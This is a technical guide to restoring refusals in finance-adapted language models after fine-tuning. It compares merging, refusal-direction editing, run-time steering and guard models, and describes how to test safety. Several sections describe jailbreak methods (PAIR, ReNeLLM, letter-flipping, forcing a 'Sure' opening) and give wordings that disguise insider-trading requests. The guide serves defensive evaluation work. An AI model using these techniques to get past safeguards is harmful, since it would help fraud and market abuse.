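The MergeAlign experiment probably avoided this imbalance. Thakkar and colleagues report that their merged model was about equally far from the finance model and the aligned model. By their formula, its distance from the finance model is the length of the alignment vector, and its distance from the aligned model is the length of the domain vector, so the two vectors must have been about equally long. Ueda and colleagues found that continued pre-training moves weights much further than supervised fine-tuning does, so a bank that trains on far more text could end up with a domain vector that overwhelms the alignment vector.

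### Merging a bank's own model

Suppose a bank has continued the pre-training of an 8-billion-parameter model on its own research and wants to make it safe enough for its analysts to use. It should first confirm that its finance model and the aligned model came from the same pretrained checkpoint. If the bank added new tokens to the vocabulary, some of the weight matrices will have different sizes, and it can't subtract them until it has dealt with the extra rows. The bank should then compare the lengths of the domain and alignment vectors in each layer. If one is much longer than the other, the combined model may lose one set of skills.

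Two quick tests can catch mistakes in the merging program. Setting the domain coefficient to 0 and the alignment coefficient to 1 should produce the aligned model, and swapping the two values should produce the finance model.

The plain sum is the best first attempt. Merging takes only minutes, so the bank can also try coefficients of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 for each vector, which makes nine models. It should choose among them with one set of questions and confirm the choice with another. Both sets should include requests for help with fraud, harmless questions from compliance staff, and the calculations its analysts do. If the bank has already set a confidence cut-off for the finance model, it has to set it again after the merge.

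The bank should test the aligned model, without any financial training, on the same questions. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiment, the merged model averaged only 3.2 points higher than the aligned model on financial tasks, and the two were almost equal on name recognition. If the difference is similarly small on the bank's own tasks, the aligned model with retrieval is the simpler choice.

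## Other repairs to a finished model

When a finance model was trained from an aligned model, the developer can usually still obtain that aligned model. Several repairs use it to change the finance model's weights without repeating the financial training. MergeAlign is the wrong repair in this case because it would add the alignment vector a second time.

### Moving partway back to the aligned model

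The simplest repair is interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the two models. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, calculate

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The same formula can be written as

merged weights = aligned weights + λ × (fine-tuned weights − aligned weights).

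The bracket contains the change that fine-tuning made, so interpolation shrinks that change by the same factor in every weight. If λ is 0.6, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.56, and one moved from −0.20 to −0.25 ends up at −0.23. Changes that taught the model to price bonds shrink by the same factor as changes that weakened its refusals.

With a LoRA adapter, the merged layer is *W* + λ*BA*. The developer only has to multiply the adapter's scaling factor by λ, and can undo the repair by restoring the original value.

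Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best task score on validation data. They repeated each run with three random seeds. To measure safety, they used the same 330 harmful requests as Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and a classifier judged the answers. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of model and task, and all figures are percentages:

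| Model and task | Harmful answers: aligned | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | Task score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.22 | 12.41 | 6.38 | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.22 | 38.85 | 4.06 | 52.42 | 57.11 | 57.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 1.22 | 11.67 | 4.27 | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.09 | 17.88 | 12.32 | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 |
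| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 9.09 | 12.42 | 11.11 | 52.71 | 57.51 | 57.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | 0.00 | 5.76 | 3.03 | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 |

Interpolation reduced harmful answers in ten of the twelve combinations and slightly increased them in the other two. Both increases were on tool use, where fine-tuning had done almost no harm. The task score rose in nine combinations and never fell by more than 0.3 points. Interpolation also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions.

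Surprisingly, a model can keep only part of its training and still do better at the task. Hayrapetyan and colleagues saw this in finance when they averaged a fine-tuned Qwen model with its starting model, so the effect isn't limited to Farn and colleagues' tasks. But Hayrapetyan's team did not test refusals and Farn's team did not test finance, so neither study shows what happens to financial skill and refusals in the same model.

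Farn and colleagues chose λ by task score alone, so a different value might have made their models safer. A bank should choose λ by testing on both financial questions and harmful requests. Suppose that before the repair, its model answers 82% of the bank's calculation questions correctly and helps with 9% of fraud requests. If those figures become 81% and 3% at a λ of 0.7, and 76% and 2% at 0.4, then 0.7 is the better choice.

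The bank also needs to check what its safety test counts as harmful. The 330 requests fall into eleven categories, one of which is tailored financial advice. A repair can therefore improve a model's score by making it refuse the work the bank built it to do.

### Choosing which changes to undo

Other methods try to be more selective. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compared three of them with interpolation on school maths and biomedical questions. One of the three, SafeMERGE, is their own. They also tested mixing safety examples into the training data. These are the maths results for two aligned models, with harmful answers judged by a classifier. All figures are percentages:

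| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 73.80 | 11.30 | 54.60 | 14.20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 78.24 | 28.30 | 77.00 | 22.10 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 77.40 | 12.50 | 77.80 | 12.50 |
| Interpolation | 77.10 | 13.50 | 65.70 | 17.70 |
| RESTA | 74.20 | 11.90 | 56.30 | 18.30 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.90 | 15.10 | 78.10 | 19.40 |
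| SafeMERGE | 78.50 | 8.80 | 78.40 | 10.10 |

Interpolation did worse here than in Farn and colleagues' tests, and on Qwen it lost half the gain in maths. A smaller λ would have this effect, so the two teams may have chosen different values.

RESTA adds a separate safety vector to the fine-tuned model. To make the vector, the developer trains a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers and subtracts that copy's weights from the aligned model's. Adding the vector pushes the fine-tuned model away from harmful behaviour, but the method does not account for what the fine-tuning changed. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, it removed nearly all the benefit of training. Llama's maths score fell to within half a point of the aligned model's, and Qwen's fell by 20.7 points. A bank that uses RESTA also has to create a deliberately harmful model and keep it secure.

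Safe LoRA projects the adapter's update onto the directions of the alignment vector. If an update runs 3 units along the alignment direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the projection keeps the 3 and drops the 4. The method preserved maths scores well, but on both models it left more harmful answers than the other repairs did.

SafeMERGE uses the same directions to identify which layers need repair. It measures the cosine similarity between each layer's update and that update's projection onto those directions. For the arrow in the example, the similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If the similarity is below a threshold, the method blends the layer's update with the update from a separate safety adapter. The other layers keep their financial training unchanged. The best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.8. For one Qwen model, the team used 0.65 and kept 70% of the fine-tuned update in the blended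 layers.

The team trained versions of the safety adapter on between 100 and 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts and kept the one that gave the fewest harmful answers. A developer can reuse the adapter for other tasks on the same starting model. The extra safety training may explain why SafeMERGE made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning.

SafeMERGE did worse in a test on finance models than in its own developers' comparison, where it looked like the clear winner. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to one finance model based on Gemma 2 and another based on Llama 2. Refusals of harmless general requests rose by 16.4 percentage points for the Gemma model and 13.7 for the Llama model. SafeMERGE's developers, Djuhera and colleagues, had checked general ability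 with tests of knowledge and instruction following, which are poor at detecting needless refusals. Chhabra's team was promoting a rival method and may not have tuned SafeMERGE as carefully as its developers would have. Even so, a bank shouldn't use SafeMERGE without testing whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

A repair can reduce harmful answers without targeting anything specific to safety. In *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it less harmful, and more noise had a larger effect. The noise also made the model worse at its task, and at the highest noise level the model could hardly do the task at all. The paper proposes a calculated change to the weights instead of noise, but the developer has to compute it during fine-tuning, so it can't repair a finished model.

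### SPECTRA

Chhabra and colleagues' own method, SPECTRA, strengthens the refusal signal inside the fine-tuned model. It needs no further training and edits at most two weight matrices in a chosen layer.

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Earlier research found a direction in these activations that marks refusal. SPECTRA reverses an earlier experiment in which researchers removed this direction from an aligned model's weights and the model stopped refusing.

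To find the direction, the team runs 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the aligned model and calculates

*r* = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

They do this at each layer and at several token positions, which gives many candidates for *r*. They then test each candidate on 32 more requests of each kind. Removing the right direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They reject any candidate whose removal greatly changes the model's responses to harmless requests.

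The team then looks for the part of a weight matrix *W* in the finance model that is most active on harmful prompts. They run harmful prompts through the model and record the matrix's outputs. They use singular value decomposition to rank the directions in those outputs by strength, and keep only the strongest. If Π is the filter that keeps these directions, the selected part of the matrix is Π*W*.

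The repair strengthens the refusal direction only within that part:

new *W* = *W* + α *r* *r*ᵀ Π*W*,

where α sets the strength. If the original matrix turns some input into the output *h*, the new matrix turns it into

*h* + α (*r* · Π*h*) *r*.

The term in brackets measures how far the filtered output already points towards refusal. Suppose *r* has length 1, α is 0.1, and the bracketed term is 20 for a request to disguise drug money and 1 for a question about bond prices. The edit then adds 2 units of the refusal direction to the first output and 0.1 to the second. It therefore amplifies an existing signal and could do little for a model that had lost that signal completely.

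In a medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues found that the layer they edited still produced about three-quarters of the signal after fine-tuning, and that most of the loss came from earlier layers. They also found that the aligned model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In an early version of the method without the filter, using the aligned model's direction reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's reduced it only to 25%.

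Although the method is described as "low-rank", the team's filter for the Llama finance model kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions, or about half. Anyone reproducing the method also needs to know the length of *r*. The paper defines both the raw difference and a version scaled to length 1, but its formula uses the symbol for the raw one. Because *r* appears twice in the formula, making it ten times as long makes the edit a hundred times as strong, so a published value of α can't be interpreted without the length of *r*.

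### SPECTRA's results on finance models

There was no standard set of harmful financial requests for the team to use, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidates and filtered them by hand to 142. They tested the same two finance models, one based on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and the other on Llama 2 with 7 billion. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Gemma 2: before repair | After | Llama 2: before repair | After |
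|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, finance prompts | 71.83 | 7.04 | 8.45 | 7.05 |
| Unsafe responses, general prompts | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Financial questions, FinanceBench | 68.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions, BoolQ | 91.0 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation | 29.41 | 13.04 | 14.49 | 5.80 |

Gemma gave unsafe responses to 102 of the 142 finance prompts before the repair and 10 after it. This is the best direct evidence that a developer can repair finance-specific safety in a finished model, and the method used no financial safety data. For Llama, the number fell from 12 to 10, too small a difference to show any effect. The team did not report how the original aligned models handled these prompts, so the results don't show whether the repair restored all the safety that fine-tuning had removed.

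Chhabra and colleagues also tested the repair against four automated attacks. On the Gemma model, the success rates of three attacks fell, from 66% to 1%, from 49% to 16% and from 65% to 0%, while the fourth rose from 8% to 10%. On the Llama model, two rates fell, from 62% to 47% and from 28% to 0%, and the other two did not change.

The large improvement in Gemma came with more false refusals, which rose by 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 harmless instructions, compared with 0.1 for Llama. The increase is small, but the instructions were general, so the test doesn't show whether the model would still explain money laundering to a compliance officer. A question like that uses many of the same words as a harmful request, so it may produce some of the refusal signal that SPECTRA amplifies.

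Gemma's BoolQ score also fell, from 91% to 86%. All the scores on the general tests are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions. The fall would then mean about ten more wrong answers.

The last row of the table should worry a bank more, because after the repair both finance models scored less than half as well at keeping to an instruction from earlier in a conversation, such as a client's statement that she can't accept any loss. The counts are small (Llama's scores are consistent with a fall from 10 to 4 of 69 conversations), and the repair raised this score for both medical models the team tested. Even so, a bank whose assistant holds long conversations should run its own test before and after the repair.

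The team tuned α and the number of directions for each model and doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for tuning. If they chose the settings on the test prompts, the results are somewhat better than the method would achieve on new prompts. A developer would probably need to repeat the tuning for another model, because even the two finance models needed different settings.

The filter may still be worth using. Chhabra and colleagues also tested an older method that adds the refusal direction regardless of the prompt, and it raised false refusals by more than 90 percentage points on both finance models. Their comparison with older methods covers only false refusals, so it doesn't show which method would have stopped the most fraud requests.

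### Steering from another model at run time

If a supplier won't say which aligned model its finance model came from, a developer can use a different aligned model to guide the finance model, without changing its weights, as it generates text.

Older methods of this kind mix the two models' predictions for the next token. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that this can ruin a specialised model's answers because the guiding model doesn't stop at the right point. A maths model that scored 79.0% on its own scored only 27.7% with guidance from Qwen3-8B. In 84.8% of the wrong answers, the model had written the correct result but kept going and ended with something else. A finance model could likewise calculate a yield correctly, then keep writing and end with a different figure.

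Their own method, CREST, published in August 2026, changes the specialised model's activations instead. The two models can come from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, so the developer first fits a matrix that converts one model's activations into the other's. This one-time setup uses 100 safe and unsafe prompts, which the developer runs through both models.

For each request, the specialised model first writes up to 15 tokens without guidance. CREST compares the activations from this draft with those from known safe and unsafe drafts. If the draft looks safe, the model continues without guidance. Otherwise, the guiding model supplies a direction from the draft towards a safe answer. CREST converts this direction with the matrix and adds it to the specialised model's activations for the next 50 tokens. The model then finishes the answer without guidance.

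Gan and colleagues tested CREST on models for code, maths and medicine, but not finance. The share of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%. The paper's figure of a 22.2% improvement is the relative change. On 450 safety-related questions, the maths model's share of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. The medical model's share stayed at 99%.

These gains are modest, and they depend on the choice of guide model and how responses are scored. With Gemma as the guide instead of Llama, the maths model's safety score was 91%, slightly below its score without guidance. On the medical test, trimming the first words of each response before a judge scored it lowered CREST's result from 99% to 96%, mainly because the trimming had cut off refusals. That drop is almost as large as the method's largest gain.

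CREST did not measurably reduce skill in any of the three fields, although the test for code was weak because the code model solved only about 23% of the programming problems even without steering. Responses took 1.3 times as long with CREST, and both models have to stay in memory. The team did not test the method against deliberate attacks.

### Do safety and skill share the same weights?

Selective repairs assume that a developer can separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect skill. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such separation (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). None of the models was adapted to finance.

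The team fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. They then filtered the resulting update using the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. If those directions were specific to safety, the filter should have reduced harmfulness with little effect on maths performance.

Filtering the fine-tuning update lowered both maths accuracy and harm. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning had raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and the average harm score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. Filtering the update down to half of its directions reduced accuracy to 65% and the harm score to 1.69. Choosing the half at random gave 64% and 1.57, so the alignment directions were no better than random ones at separating harm from skill.

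Ponkshe and colleagues also trained separate models on maths and on harmful answers. When they started from standard aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. They conclude that the directions alignment uses are simply those in which changing the weights strongly affects behaviour, whether good or bad.

This is a serious problem for Safe LoRA, which treats the alignment directions as the safe ones, and may explain why so many harmful answers remained when Djuhera and colleagues tested it. SafeMERGE is less vulnerable because it uses the directions only to choose layers and gets its refusals from a separate adapter. The choice of layers still matters, because when Djuhera's team chose them by the size of the update instead, Llama's maths score fell to 42.1% and the model still gave harmful answers to 17.4% of requests.

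The objection is weaker for SPECTRA, which needs only one direction along which the activations from harmful and harmless prompts differ on average. Such a difference can exist even if the two sets of activations have largely the same main directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. Still, Gemma's reading score fell and both models became worse at following instructions, which suggests that the repair affects more than refusals.

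Interpolation doesn't depend on any separation, since it shrinks every change equally. It can work if a model can do its task with only part of the fine-tuning change, and its refusals recover as soon as that change shrinks. Farn and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though the researchers did not test it. Ponkshe's models had also been trained directly on harmful answers, whereas a bank's model normally would not be.

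### Faults that come with the source model

Farn and colleagues warn that a model merged by interpolation may also inherit biases or unsafe behaviour from the aligned model. They did not test this directly, but their results show how the aligned model limits the repair. Aligned Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.09% of the 330 requests, and the interpolated Qwen models gave them to between 7.88% and 12.32%. The aligned Llama model gave them to only 1.22%, so moving back towards it could reduce harmful answers much more.

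Interpolation also weakens the financial knowledge that the bank's training added. For example, if the aligned model had learned an old tax threshold and the bank's training corrected it, interpolation weakens that correction. No one has measured how often this happens, but the bank can check by repeating its questions about recently changed rules after the merge.

In SafeMERGE, the safety adapter can also introduce faults. An adapter trained on data like Paramkusham's could make a finance model refuse less often, so the developer should test the adapter alone before merging it.

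### Choosing a repair

Interpolation is the best repair to try first on a model with a known aligned ancestor. It takes almost no compute, has worked on several models, and gives the bank a baseline that any more complicated repair has to beat. If no value of λ works acceptably on both financial questions and harmful requests, the bank should try SPECTRA or SafeMERGE and compare the repaired models' false refusals as carefully as their harmful answers.

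A bank that still has its training data can also train again with example refusals mixed in. In Djuhera and colleagues' maths tests, this beat interpolation and Safe LoRA on safety for both models and kept nearly all of the maths skill. Retraining takes longer than merging, but the bank can choose refusals that cover fraud and unfair lending.

Whichever repair it uses, the bank has to set any confidence cut-offs again, because none of these experiments measured calibration.

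| Repair | What it needs | What it costs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | The aligned model and the fine-tuned model | Minutes of computing; some financial skill if λ is too low | First, whenever the aligned ancestor is available and refuses well |
| RESTA | The aligned model, harmful training data and a deliberately harmful copy | An extra training run; nearly all the gain from fine-tuning in some tests | Rarely, because other repairs keep more skill |
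| Safe LoRA | The pretrained model, the aligned model and the adapter | Little computing or skill; many harmful answers may remain | When the bank can't give up any skill and has no safety data |
| SafeMERGE | The same models, plus a safety adapter trained on 100 to 2,500 examples | A short training run; possibly many more false refusals | When interpolation isn't enough and the bank has good safety data |
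| SPECTRA | The aligned model, the fine-tuned model, and sets of harmful and harmless prompts | Tuning for each model; possible loss of reading skill and of attention to earlier instructions | When a finance model complies with many harmful requests and the bank can't retrain it |
| Run-time steering with CREST | Access to the finance model's activations, any well-aligned model, and about 100 safe and unsafe prompts | About 30% more time per response and memory for a second model | When the aligned ancestor is unknown or unavailable, after a trial on financial requests |

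## Testing the model before release and monitoring it in use

A developer should run the same tests, with the same prompts and settings, on the pretrained, aligned, finance-adapted and repaired models to separate the effects of financial training from those of a repair.

### Four models and five measures

The aligned model is the most important comparison, because a bank could usually deploy it instead of the adapted one. Refusing 90% of fraud requests is less acceptable if the aligned model refuses 98%. Testing the pretrained model shows how much skill it had before any adaptation. It doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the developer has to put a few worked examples in its prompt. Its safety scores may also be too high, because a judge may count incoherent text as safe.

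| Measure | What to run | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial skill by task | The bank's own tasks, each with its own score | A loss on one task behind gains on others, as with ConvFinQA after merging |
| General safety | Harmful requests on many subjects | Help with financial misconduct |
| Finance-specific safety | Requests for help with crimes and conduct breaches: plain, reworded, and spread over several turns | Harmless questions that get an unsuitable answer; rules of other countries |
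| False refusals | Harmless questions that share their vocabulary with harmful ones | Answers too vague to be useful |
| Calibration with abstention | Complete questions, and incomplete ones like those in RealFin | Abstentions that don't say what is missing; the effect of a different prompt |

Test settings can change the results as much as training does. Fraser and colleagues ran one safety test five times on the same model, and the scores varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them. Scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original models. The team also changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of harmful requests that the Llama models fulfilled, but made no clear difference for the Mistral models. A developer should therefore test at the temperature the bank will use,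 with the bank's own system prompt and template, and repeat each test several times.

### How FinSafetyBench works and what it found

FinSafetyBench is the most detailed public test of finance-specific safety. It contains 1,881 harmful requests, each in English and Chinese. Hou and colleagues wrote 1,201 of them from Chinese court judgments and CFA practice questions, and took the other 680 from three earlier collections, including *TRIDENT*.

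For each court case, one language model summarised what the offender had done, and a second turned the summary into a request that gives some background and asks for practical steps. The team then gave every request to a general model, Qwen2.5-32B, and kept only those it consistently refused. Three finance graduates who had passed the second level of the CFA exams checked the requests in both languages.

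The eleven crimes are money laundering, tax evasion, bribery, insider trading, market manipulation, cybercrime, fraud, forgery, false invoicing, misrepresentation and the misuse of entrusted funds. The three ethical categories are harming customers' interests, harming an employer's interests, and lacking independence and objectivity. The crimes follow Chinese criminal law, so a bank outside China has to add the offences and conduct rules that apply to it.

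The team tested five general models and one finance model, XuanYuan-13B, first with the plain requests and then with three attacks. PAIR uses a second model to keep rewording the request until the target complies. ReNeLLM rewords the request and hides it inside a task such as completing code or filling in a table. FlipAttack reverses the order of the letters or words and asks the model to restore the text and carry out the instruction. The table shows the attack success rate for crimes in English, in percent:

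| Model | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 29.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 40.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.4 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 34.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.1 | 92.1 | 79.4 | 93.1 |
| XuanYuan-13B (finance) | 34.8 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 6.5 |

XuanYuan, the finance model, did much worse than the general models on plain requests. In Chinese, it complied with 18.8% of requests about crimes, while no general model exceeded 3%. It appears to compare better under attack. For crimes in English, only Llama 3 had a lower average compliance rate across the three attacks, and Hou and colleagues suggest that financial training may have made XuanYuan more robust.

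FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request, better explains XuanYuan's lower average attack success rate. XuanYuan complied with 34.8% of the plain requests but only 6.5% of the scrambled ones. The team thinks the model concentrated on the flipping instruction and overlooked what the text asked for. Without FlipAttack, XuanYuan's average is 83%, close to the 86 to 94% of every general model except Llama. A low attack success rate can mean that the model didn't understand the requests, so a developer should read some of the answers before treating it as evidence of safety.

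Testing in only one language can also mislead. PAIR succeeded against Llama 3 on 34.8% of the English requests about crimes and 78.6% of the Chinese requests with the same meaning.

The benchmark probably understates the risk from requests that sound like normal work, because the team would have discarded any that Qwen2.5 answered during construction. The successful attacks show how such requests can be worded. A model refused a direct request about insider trading but answered when the prompt described trading around a business integration that did not yet appear in the accounts. Other successful prompts claimed to be for academic research or invented an urgent deadline. A bank can have its compliance staff write requests in this style for its own test.

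### Do finance-adapted models do worse elsewhere?

CNFinBench, a Chinese benchmark, gives a broader comparison. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested 22 models on it, five of them adapted to finance. Its safety tests include single harmful requests and 321 conversations in which another model applies pressure over four turns. The averages below come from the paper's individual results, and a higher score is safer:

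| Test | 11 open general models | 5 finance models |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests for help with misconduct | 71.8 | 63.1 |
| Single requests to abuse a financial application | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Conversations: direct encouragement to break the law | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| Conversations: abuse of access or procedures | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| Conversations: manipulation of financial judgement | 84.5 | 49.8 |

The finance models were much worse than the general ones at resisting manipulation of financial judgement, and about as good at resisting the abuse of applications and procedures. Most of the finance models are smaller and older than the general ones, and Ding and colleagues did not test the models these were adapted from. One of the five finance models, which has 70 billion parameters, is labelled a base version and may never have had refusal training. Even Fin-R1, the best known, scored below the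 general Qwen3-14B on all five tests, but Qwen3-14B is twice its size and a generation newer.

One of the finance models, ICE-INTERN-7B, scored 80.8 and 90.8 for safety on the single requests, higher than nearly all the open general models. It also scored zero at detecting payment fraud and zero or close to it on most practical tasks. Its safety scores were probably high because it produced little of use to anyone, including criminals. This is a good reason to report skill and safety scores together.

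The conversations revealed weaknesses that the single requests did not reveal. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 99.9 on the two sets of single requests but only 44.6 on conversations about abusing access or procedures. Across all the models, the average number of violations in those conversations rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth. Employees and clients also ask follow-up questions, so a bank's test needs to include conversations in which the user rephrases a refused request to sound more reasonable.

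*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including the finance models Fin-R1, DianJin-R1-7B and XuanYuan-FinX1, on 15,680 items. The finance models' clearest weakness was privacy. In the privacy tests, the prompt contained invented personal details, such as bank account numbers, followed by a request for one of them. The three finance models almost never refused to give out the information.

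Hu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, and they have some evidence for it, since the three models come from two families, Qwen and Llama. But they did not test the starting models either. Their questions are also very short, and an employee with permission may have a good reason to ask for a client's account number. A bank adapting the test should specify who is asking and what that person may see.

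The finance models did no worse than the general models on other measures. When Hu and colleagues removed the figures needed to answer a question, the three finance models still gave an answer and called it certain in 24 to 29% of cases, compared with 16 to 38% for the eight general models. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 were among the best at judging loan applicants consistently when the team changed the applicants' age, race or gender.

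The attack that worked on nearly every model in *FinTrust* searched for prompts that made the model start its answer with a word such as "Sure". Its success is further evidence, this time on financial requests, that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer.

Together, the three benchmarks show that published finance models often have weaker safeguards than good general ones. They don't show how much of this weakness financial training caused, because none tested a finance model alongside the model it was adapted from. The developer has both models and can make that comparison.

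### Scoring by keyword, classifier and human review

Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" to detect refusals takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a change in punctuation caused one model's refusals to be counted as unsafe answers, so its safety appeared to collapse. Hou and colleagues compared keyword scoring with a language model that rated each answer from 1 to 10. On Chinese requests about crimes, keyword scoring gave an attack success rate of 97.7% and the judge model gave 92.3%. The correlation between their verdicts on individual Chinese answers was only 0.06, so knowing one method's verdict barely helped predict the other's.

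A classifier or judge model can recognise a refusal whatever its wording, but the developer has to know which answers it counts as failures. Hou and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it scored 10, which requires a complete answer to the harmful request. A bank would probably also count answers that scored 8 or 9, which contained illegal steps along with warnings or some lawful advice. A detector of toxic language, such as the one Caillaut and colleagues used, would miss these answers if they were politely worded.

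Judges also make mistakes, and these matter more when failures are rare. In Hou and colleagues' study, three people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and found that it caught 91.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the others. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the judge would flag about 18 of them and about 41 harmless answers. The measured failure rate would be 5.9%, although the true rate was 2%. Such errors hardly matter when an attack succeeds 90% of the time, but at a 2% failure rate they could make a bank reject a good repair.

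People should therefore read every answer that the judge flags, along with a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote each one. In this example, the 59 flagged answers would take an afternoon to read. Reviewers need written rules and a way to settle disagreements, because even experts often differ. When three financial experts labelled 1,050 pairs of requests and answers for the FinGuard study described below, their initial agreement was 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs they could not agree on.

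### How many prompts and how many seeds

If a model gives 3 harmful answers to 200 prompts, its measured failure rate is 1.5%. The usual formula for a 95% range,

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

gives −0.2% to 3.2%, which can't be right because a rate can't be negative. The Wilson formula works better for rare failures. With *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*).

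For 3 failures in 200 prompts, the numerator is 0.0246 ± 0.0194 and the denominator is 1.019, so the range is about 0.5% to 4.3%. A bank that wants a failure rate below 2% can't conclude from this test that the model meets that target. With 15 failures in 1,000 prompts, the measured rate is the same but the range narrows to 0.9% to 2.5%. Both ranges apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble the requests the model will receive, which no formula can guarantee.

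To compare two models, the developer should look at the prompts on which their results differ. Suppose the aligned model fails on 3 of 200 prompts and the adapted model fails on 9. Both fail on 2 of the same prompts, so only the adapted model fails on 7 and only the aligned model fails on 1. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. With numbers this small, a threefold rise in failures can be weak evidence that training made the model worse.

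Running 200 prompts on models from three training seeds gives 600 answers but tests only 200 different requests, so the developer shouldn't put 600 into the formula. Comparing the three models' results shows whether the training method works reliably. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread between seeds, so the next retraining may turn out worse even if nobody changes the data. The bank will deploy only one of the trained models, and that exact checkpoint needs the full set of tests.

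### Checking requests and answers with a guard model

A guard model is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. Checking answers matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer, but the bank has to hold back each answer until it is checked.

General guards often miss financial violations. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe one built for finance. They used a large model to extract prohibited behaviour from 3,120 documents by Chinese regulators, and three experts helped sort it into 11 categories and 35 subcategories. They then generated requests that break these rules, including disguised ones, and a harmless counterpart for each. For example, a request to fabricate financial statements is paired with a question about how to identify fabricated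 ones. Such pairs are also a good way to test for false refusals.

Several models answered the requests, including some without safety training, and a group of Qwen models labelled the answers by majority vote. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on about 496,000 of these examples. In a second stage, the same model took turns writing requests and classifying them. For each request, the model made several attempts at the label, and if *s* is the share that were right, the reward for writing the request was

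exp(−(*s* − 0.5)² ÷ 2σ²),

where σ controls how quickly the reward falls. The reward is highest when half the attempts are right, so the model learned to write requests that were difficult but not impossible to classify.

The experts labelled 1,020 pairs of requests and answers as a test. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting violations. The last row, calculated from the numbers of unsafe examples, shows what a guard would score if it flagged everything:

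| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| FinGuard without the second stage | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (general model) | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 (general model) | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (general guard) | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting (general guard) | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinGuard's starting model | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

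FinGuard's result on answers is impressive, but its result on requests is less so because 73% of the test requests are violations, and a guard that flagged every request would score 84.4. The paper does not report how often FinGuard flags harmless requests, which a bank would need to know. For example, a bank might receive 10,000 requests a day, of which 50 seek help with a violation. A guard that caught 90% of those 50 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 543 alerts a day, of which only 45 would be correct.

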